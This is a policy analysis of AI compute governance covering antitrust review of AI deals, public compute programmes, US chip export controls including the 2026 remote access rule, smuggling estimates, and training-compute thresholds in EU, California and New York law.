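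The department is also asking about Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's rivals would have reason to worry if models on the site ran best on Nvidia chips, or if Nvidia could see which competing products developers were adopting.

US authorities cleared or declined to challenge a series of large AI deals in early 2026, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). This record doesn't suggest strict enforcement. In the same period, a court threw out expanded merger notification rules, and the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division left. The OECD warns more generally that hires and partnerships can fall below the size at which companies must notify a merger. Lower thresholds or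 a power to call in smaller deals would close part of that gap, but authorities would also review more harmless deals.

### How governments supply compute

Competition cases take years, and even a successful one doesn't provide universities with chips. Several governments have therefore bought their own computers or paid part of users' computing bills.

The table compares the main programmes. Its figures date mostly from 2024 and 2025.

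| Programme | Capacity | Public cost | Who is eligible | How applicants get compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | Time on federal supercomputers, plus donated cloud credits | Mostly existing budgets; a task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years | US researchers, teachers, non-profits and some start-ups with federal grants | Reviewers assess proposals |
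| EU AI factories | 19 selected; the largest machine has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | About €10 billion from the EU and member states for 2021–2027, including other supercomputing | Start-ups, small companies, researchers and public bodies | Quick checks for small requests, peer review for large ones |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Up to five, with about 100,000 chips each | €20 billion fund, alongside private money | Companies and researchers | Consortia compete to build them and sell part of the capacity |
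| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge | £225 million for the Bristol machine | Researchers, small companies and public bodies | Separate routes for small and large projects |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 accelerators in private data centres | About $550 million for compute | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Officials approve projects and pay part of the rent |
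| Chinese city vouchers | Existing private and state data centres | For example, 600 million yuan in Shanghai and up to 500 million yuan a year in Shenzhen | Mostly local companies and research groups | The city refunds part of a rental contract |

India's public computing programme uses cloud companies' chips, so the government did not have to build a data centre. Companies submitted hourly prices for each type of chip, and others could join by matching the lowest bid. The government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. In 2025 this brought the average price down to about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar.

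Chinese vouchers require more money from the user. Under Shenzhen's scheme, an established company can recover half the cost of renting compute to train a model, up to 10 million yuan. To get the largest grant, it must therefore spend 10 million yuan of its own on a contract worth 20 million yuan. This discourages frivolous requests but favours companies that already have investors.

Buyers and sellers share a subsidy in the same way as a tax, so it can raise rents as well as help users. With the earlier short-run elasticities, a voucher open to every renter would leave renters with only 10% of the benefit, and data-centre owners would get the other 90% through higher rents. A voucher for a few hundred research groups would barely move the market price, so those groups would keep most of the benefit. But unless capacity grew, the chips they used would come from other customers.

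### Who received compute and what they made with it

The best evidence on public computing programmes comes from large awards with a clear goal. In 2024 an EU competition divided 8 million chip-hours among four of 94 applicants. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, used 2 million hours on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI to train a language model with 30 billion parameters. The model, which Tilde released in 2025, focuses on smaller European languages that large developers had neglected.

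India made a larger commitment to a single company, approving 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 17.9 million chip-hours, for the start-up Sarvam AI. At 40% of peak speed, that is enough for about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights in February 2026. It clearly used the subsidy to build working systems, though it might have found the chips without public help.

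The American pilot spread its resources more widely, supporting 35 projects in its first round in May 2024 and over 400 research teams by August 2025. These counts are evidence of demand, but only weak evidence that the projects were good or would not have happened anyway. A better evaluation would compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out, tracking both groups' publications, models and companies for several years. The programmes could make this possible by publishing reviewers' scores and the amount of compute each project used.

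China illustrates the risk of building computing capacity before there is demand for it. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, by some local estimates, up to 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was idle. Some investors had little experience of running data centres, and had built them far from customers or equipped them poorly for inference. Vouchers can fill idle capacity cheaply, but only where the equipment is suitable for the work.

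### The gap with the largest companies

Even the largest public programmes have little compute compared with a hyperscaler. At the start of 2026, Google owned roughly 3.75 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's 15 million. The Bristol machine has 5,448 chips, each about as powerful as an H100, so Google had nearly 700 times as much compute. Microsoft's initial donation of $20 million in cloud credits to the American pilot would pay for about 830 H100s for a year at $2.74 per chip per hour.

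The European gigafactories would narrow the gap only briefly. Five sites with 100,000 chips each, at 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, would total 1.15 million H100-equivalents. If world capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 160 million by the start of 2028, and the five sites would have 0.7% of it. Chips twice as fast would raise their share to 1.4%.

Public programmes therefore can't give every researcher the means to compete at the frontier. They can still help a lot with work that needs less compute, such as testing published models or studying how they fail. A hundred projects with 50 chips each may produce more knowledge than one project with 5,000. But if a government wants an independent public model close to the frontier, it has to concentrate its compute in a few projects and give most applicants nothing.

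### Does the money just go to Nvidia?

Critics object that public compute programmes tax the public to buy chips from Nvidia, the company whose dominance caused concern. The figures partly support this objection. At $40,000 to $50,000 each, 100,000 Blackwell chips for one gigafactory would cost $4 billion to $5 billion. At Nvidia's usual margin, $3 billion to $3.7 billion of that would be gross profit. Researchers also learn to use Nvidia's CUDA software on public machines, which strengthens the company's hold on future customers.

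Donations have a similar effect. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation agreed to give $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project led by the research institute Ai2 to build open AI models. The project gives the public models it can inspect, and it benefits Nvidia by making more researchers familiar with the company's products.

But five gigafactories would spend about $20 billion to $25 billion on chips over several years, and Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in a single quarter. Public orders of this size don't create Nvidia's dominance or do much to prolong it. Governments can also choose other suppliers. LUMI runs on AMD chips and the Cambridge machine on Intel ones. India accepted bids for AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google chips as well as Nvidia's. China has gone much further. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to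 use only domestic AI chips.

When a public computing programme buys from a weaker supplier, researchers may spend months adapting software that already works on Nvidia chips. A reasonable compromise is to reserve part of the programme for other chips and pay engineers to adapt common research software. Everyone could then use the adapted software, including companies too small to pay for the work themselves.

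### Concentration makes supervision easier

Competition policy and AI regulation can conflict. A regulator could learn about over 70% of the world's AI computing power from five companies. If the same capacity were split among companies with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, there would be over 1,000 of them. A large company can also pay for security teams and record-keeping that would bankrupt a small one, and with fewer close rivals it may feel less pressure to release a model before testing it properly.

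Market power also makes compute more expensive. A chip that costs $6,250 to supply sells for $25,000 at a 75% gross margin, but would sell for $12,500 at a 50% margin. Nvidia's margin therefore restrains demand far more than a 2% chip tax would, although the money goes to shareholders instead of the public. Someone who wants AI to slow down has reason to be wary of policies that make chips cheaper. During a shortage, however, competition between chip designers might not cut prices much, because TSMC could still make only so many chips. More of the profit might instead go to TSMC, the memory companies and data-centre owners.

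However, having few companies to supervise is little help if the regulator is unwilling to act against them. Kirkwood notes that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 disrupted government services, health care, schools and policing. A government that depends on a cloud company in this way can't easily order it to shut down its data centres. The company also knows much more about the technology than its regulator does, and can offer jobs to the regulator's best staff.

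Concentration also gives a handful of executives the power to decide which developers get compute and on what terms. They may use that power well, but customers and voters have few ways to correct them if they don't. There is therefore a case for dispersing compute even if competition doesn't lower prices.

Competition law can also hinder safety agreements. If rival developers agreed to limit the size of their training runs, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output, even if they were sincerely worried about safety. A limit set by law would avoid most of that risk. Companies could also ask for an exemption, but a broad one might let them fix prices or exclude newcomers in the name of safety.

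The conflict is smaller than it appears, because a government can disperse some stages of the supply chain without dispersing others. Even with more competition between chip designers, TSMC would still make most of their chips. If customers could easily switch between Amazon, Microsoft and Google, they would gain bargaining power, but the number of large data-centre owners would stay the same.

Public compute can also give thousands of people access to a few well-supervised machines. A university group in Bristol can train a model without owning any chips, and the operator can keep records of large jobs. But the state then decides who gets compute, and a researcher whose work embarrasses a minister might prefer to rent from a private company. Programmes can reduce this danger by using independent reviewers, and governments can keep the private market competitive so that applicants have another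 option.

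## Export controls on chips and remote access

Export controls keep chips from certain buyers, whatever they offer to pay. The United States has used them since 2022 to limit the computing power of Chinese companies, and in November 2026 it extended them to chips that those companies rent in other countries.

### How a licence requirement works

An export control usually makes a sale illegal unless the seller has a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets one. Wilfully exporting without a required licence is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

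Suppose a cloud company in Singapore orders 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a data centre in Malaysia. The seller must first classify the chips using BIS's list of controlled goods, which numbers accelerators 3A090 and the servers that contain them 4A090. The main entry covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and a B300 has a TPP of about 54,000. The entry also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and high performance for their area, so that designers can't avoid the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

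The seller then checks the destination, the end user and the end use, and a problem with any of them can create a licence requirement. BIS sorts countries into groups and requires a licence for some of those groups. A sale may also need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies, or has a parent company in a restricted country. Even when the buyer and country are acceptable, the seller needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use the chips for a restricted purpose. "Knowledge" here includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by ignoring obvious warning signs.

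TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and they may never enter the United States. American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or factory equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule covers nearly all leading accelerators.

Finally, BIS decides whether to grant the licence. A presumption of denial works much like a ban, because officials refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without a presumed answer. Switching between these policies can matter more than the licence requirement itself, because few companies apply when they expect a refusal.

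### From the A100 to the H200

The first broad controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. According to BIS (2023), they were meant to restrict China's military modernisation and its ability to violate human rights. The controls covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed its connections and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, which became the H800.

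In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from the test, which brought both Chinese versions under control. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its size would have needed a licence. The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS required licences for them in April 2025. In each round, BIS published a technical limit and Nvidia designed the best chip that fitted under it.

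BIS also extended its controls up the supply chain. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more foreign-made goods, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. A month later it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled accelerators unless they can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a blacklisted designer to place orders through another company.

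The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the most ambitious of these measures, would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. Close allies would have had easy access, while most other countries would have been capped at 790 million TPP each up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also covered the weights of some of the most powerful models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

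In January 2026 the administration loosened its controls on chip exports to China. The new policy, published in the Federal Register (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which had needed a licence less than a year earlier.

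The policy imposes conditions in addition to the 25% charge described earlier. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen its own remote users.

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated that the policy could permit exports of up to a million chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a similar estimate of 900,000 H200-equivalents from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Actual sales could fall below these ceilings because BIS can refuse any application and Beijing can refuse the chips, as it did with the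 H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025.

The cap has two weaknesses. Because it counts each product separately, a second chip that qualifies gets its own allowance. It also depends on American purchases of the same chip, which are a poor measure of how much computing power China could safely have. The certificate about American orders is also hard to trust in a year when buyers waited over twelve months for chips, although the policy allows for normal lead times.

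### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to it in Shanghai. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule controls the chips that a data centre needs to offer the service, without fully reversing that advice.

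*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) took effect on 19 November. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing. A supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. That group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

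A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, explains how far the requirement extends:

- It follows the chips after the first sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the change of use can itself require a licence.
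- Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement. Other US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but suppliers can't use that exemption here.
- The count covers linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The main threat to them seems to be losing access to new chips. That could be enough to make them comply, since a cloud company that can't buy the next generation will soon lose its customers. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements, so some operators may challenge the rule in court.

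The licence requirement also has a less obvious gap within the United States. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so a data centre in Virginia that never moves a chip abroad appears to fall outside it.

**Recommender systems.** The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS argues that they don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, could therefore rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to select videos but would need a licence to train a chatbot on them. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that exempt access must be only for recommendation and is subject to reporting duties. But the same accelerators can do both jobs, and an operator may not be able to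 tell which one a customer is running.

Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted elsewhere. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, provided that the companies concerned file monthly reports. The Singaporean company in the example above now needs its supplier to get a licence, but Microsoft could build a data centre nearby without one. American companies may well be easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives the largest cloud companies an advantage over local rivals in some of the fastest-growing markets.

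The rule also narrows the ways a factory can overcome the presumption about advanced chips when the designer comes from a country subject to licensing. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or tighter licensing, which should concern the five named countries most.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The number of chips allowed without a licence follows from a simple division:

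number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre could provide up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without exceeding the licensing threshold. The B300 performs about 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 13,500 × 4, or 54,000, and the limit is 222 chips. Nvidia sells chips of this generation in racks of 72, so a data centre could provide three full racks without a licence.

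| Chip | TPP | Most chips below the threshold | Combined 8-bit speed (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 1.0 × 10^18 |

The last column shows that a developer training in 8-bit gets a third less speed under the threshold from B300s than from H100s. This is because TPP is based on the number format that gives the highest score, which for the B300 is 4-bit arithmetic. Most training probably did not yet use 4-bit numbers in late 2025, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). If 4-bit training becomes normal, the same 222 B300s will deliver 3.0 × 10^18 operations a second, twice as much as the H100s.

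Renting 757 H100s for a year costs about $18 million at $2.74 an hour. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in that year, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years. The rule therefore keeps a Chinese company from training a frontier model at a single foreign site without a licence, but it still allows substantial training runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model that made it famous at the end of 2024. That would take about five months on 757 H100s.

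The obvious way to avoid a threshold like this is to split the work between data centres. The definition of linked data centres covers training fairly well, because sites that work on one model have to exchange data constantly. Inference is harder to cover, because a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and send each user's question to whichever was free. No provider would exceed the threshold, and it isn't obvious that the customer's own software would turn ten separate businesses into a "unified whole". Companies can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites among the main issues they should address.

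### How many chips got through

The best public estimate of diverted chips, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips publicly alleged to have gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine tenths of that total comes from a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and from reporting about chips apparently missing from data centres run by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Most of the allegations have not been proved in court.

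The number of alleged cases must then be scaled up to include undetected ones. If investigators detect 80% of diverted chips, 300,000 alleged chips imply a total of 375,000. If they detect 10%, the total is 3 million. Neither total allows for false allegations or chips that never arrived. Epoch AI's second method estimates how many vendors sell restricted chips inside China and how many chips each one sells. The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 chips.

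CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) presents the Grunewald and Fist estimate mentioned earlier, and the newsletter ChinaTalk has published a comparable one. The table shows Epoch AI's conversions of all three estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
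| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, but a $3.2 billion gap is hard to dismiss.

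Chips clearly get past the controls in numbers large enough to matter to Chinese developers, but 660,000 H100-equivalents was only about 3% of the world's stock. None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice that was generally legal until the November rule.

### The gap in computing power

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

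China can't yet fill the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also estimates 4%, using what the Council considers very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's factories. The Institute for Progress expected China to produce only 1% to 2% as much as the United States. The Council and the Institute both favour tight controls, but Epoch AI's more detailed count supports them on this point.

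Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories make little of. It has been relying partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If it could use only Chinese memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times the entire domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028. Controls on lithography machines add a second limit, because Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

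I think the most persuasive evidence that export controls work concerns memory and factory equipment more than finished chips. A smuggler can hide an accelerator in an ordinary shipment of servers, but replacing the missing factory equipment requires an industry that China expects to spend years building.

It's harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. American companies would have had a large lead anyway, since they design the best chips and have more money to spend on them. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch AI's count. Low revenue limits how many chips they can buy, but a shortage of chips also reduces their revenue by limiting how many customers they can serve.

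### What scarcity taught Chinese developers

Chinese developers have become good at working with limited hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Its engineers wrote software to reduce the effect of the delays and did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips across 16 racks, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's systems.

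Neither more efficient techniques nor linking more chips together removes Chinese companies' disadvantage. DeepSeek published its techniques, so American companies could apply them to far more chips. If a new technique doubles what everyone gets from an hour of computing, a company with ten times as many chips still gets ten times as much. Linking more chips together uses up chips that are already in short supply. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

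RAND also explains how China could have both good models and a severe chip shortage. A country can train competitive models by concentrating its chips on a few important projects, but this leaves fewer for other developers, for experiments and for users. A strong Chinese model therefore does not prove that the controls failed, because a shortage affects those few projects least.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the controls are about advanced AI, not semiconductors themselves. By that standard, a chip shortage in China doesn't prove that the controls work. If a concentrated effort produces one model that can design weapons or break into networks, the controls have failed at their main purpose, even if most Chinese companies are still waiting for hardware.

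### Tight controls, wide sales or a quota

Supporters of tight controls argue that, because of the shortage, every chip sold to China adds to its total supply. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so an imported H200 would not replace a Huawei chip. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. In its estimate, unlimited H200 sales would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the use of 4-bit arithmetic.

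The actual policy has a cap, which makes the effect smaller but still large. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. If a million of Nvidia's H200s went to China, Nvidia's other customers would get 22 million H100-equivalents, about 12 times China's total of 1.88 million. These figures leave out smuggled chips and chips from other designers, such as Google. The quota would more than double China's supply compared with Huawei's chips alone.

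The argument for selling chips widely to China rests on long-term effects. The sales give Nvidia money it can spend on research, and Chinese developers who write for CUDA will find it harder to switch to Huawei. A ban gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which would make a ban pointless as well as expensive. Chris McGuire, a former US official, disputes that in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and the production figures support McGuire's view.

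The argument about dependence on CUDA is better, but its timing is wrong. It assumes that Huawei needs customers, but for now the company is limited by its supply of memory. Beijing has also shown it will protect Huawei's market itself, by blocking imports of the H20 and another of Nvidia's weaker chips. Selling Nvidia chips widely in China might do more to hold Huawei back after 2028, when Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease, but by then the chips already sold would have been training Chinese models for two years.

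Under a quota, Chinese companies get older chips and American companies get the revenue, while Washington still withholds the newest generation and can stop sales. Legal supply also undercuts smugglers. An H200 worth $30,000 costs $37,500 after the 25% charge, while Epoch AI reports that restricted chips can resell in China for one and a half to two times the original price. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington first allowed H20 sales again in 2025. Legal H200 sales would do less to reduce smuggling of the latest chips, because an H200 can't fully replace them.

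Enforcement is the weak point of a quota. Once the chips are in China, BIS has to rely on the buyer to screen remote users and has few ways to check. The two 2026 rules also fit together awkwardly. A Chinese company might get a licence for 10,000 H200s in Shanghai, where American inspectors have little access, yet a provider would need a separate licence to rent it 800 of the same chips in Malaysia, where inspection should be easier.

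If Washington keeps allowing chip sales to China, it would do better to set a single annual limit on the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all chips sold or rented to China. The evidence for controlling memory and chipmaking equipment is strong enough that Washington should not allow wide sales of either, even under a quota.

### Bills in Congress

BIS changed its policy on China several times in 2025 and 2026, and some members of Congress want to make the next change harder. Morrison Foerster notes predictions of intense congressional oversight. Several bills would go further than oversight:

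- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access. It would then no longer have to act through the movement of chips.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block certain chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales.
- The SAFE Chips Act would order the department to refuse licences for the more powerful chips for 30 months.
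- The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers first.
- The Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where exported chips are.

Like the tax bills, these bills will lapse if they do not become law by 3 January 2027. A statute would give companies more certainty, but fixed technical limits could become outdated. A limit that Congress set at the level of the H200 in 2026 might look either trivial or reckless by 2029.

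### China's own controls

China responded to the November rule by threatening unspecified countermeasures. It had proposed its own export controls a month earlier. The draft of 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

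China's draft export controls cover know-how and models, areas where China has something others want, while the American controls focus on hardware. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. This limits the harm to Chinese developers who have built a following abroad by giving models away.

The two governments now treat remote access in opposite ways. The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not accessing it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A bank in Brazil could therefore keep sending questions to a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the developer would need a licence to install it in the bank's own data centre. Chinese companies would keep the foreign revenue and control of the weights, but the American rules make it harder for them to get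 the computing power to answer those questions.

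## Compute thresholds that trigger legal duties

The US chip rules count the computing capacity in a data centre. The European Union, California and New York instead count the operations a developer uses to train a model, and attach legal duties to models above a certain total.

A developer that crosses one of these thresholds can still train and sell the model, but it has to take steps such as notifying a regulator, testing the model or publishing a safety plan. None of these laws forbids training above a fixed limit, though some proposals would. A threshold that catches a harmless model wastes some of the developer's time and money, but missing a dangerous model is worse because nobody then has to examine it.

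### Why laws count training compute

A regulator that waits for a model to show dangerous abilities may act too late. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the most suitable first filter for now. A developer has to book its chips in advance, so it can estimate the total compute before the model exists. A cloud company can check the figure against its own records without seeing the developer's data or code. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies.

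Training compute predicts a model's capabilities, but only roughly. As compute increases, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities are harder to predict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

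Compute is an even less reliable indicator of how dangerous a model is. A small model trained on data about viruses might help a terrorist more than a much larger chatbot would. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute are risky, and they would leave part of that problem to other laws. They would use compute to decide which models a regulator looks at, and test results to decide which safeguards each model needs.

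### Estimating a training run

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For every token in the training data, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

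6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use. The example is close to the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25.

Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion weights per token, training it on the same data would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below all three thresholds.

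Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also allow an estimate based on hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved

At 40% of peak speed, 20,000 H100s would perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 53 days. An inspector who knew only that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of peak would estimate 2.7 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range is above the EU threshold and below the American ones, so a rough estimate is enough here, though models close to a threshold would need a more precise one.

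### The three laws

The EU's AI Act starts with a much lower figure. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer of such a model must document it and comply with copyright law.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

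The developer can argue that its model should escape these duties because it is less capable than the most advanced ones. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission has broad leeway in judging such comparisons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act exempts models that developers use only for research before release. It also exempts free, open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk.

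California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that lawmakers changed it to cover the same models as California's. Under both laws, a company that uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model is a frontier developer. If it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties.

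| | European Union | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Cost of renting H100s to reach it | About $19 million | About $190 million | About $190 million |
| Duties for every developer above it | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
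| Extra duties for large developers | None | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish a safety framework and register with the state |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or member states object | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature |

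New York's AI safety law has a definition of catastrophic risk that covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The incident reports that companies file under the law are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

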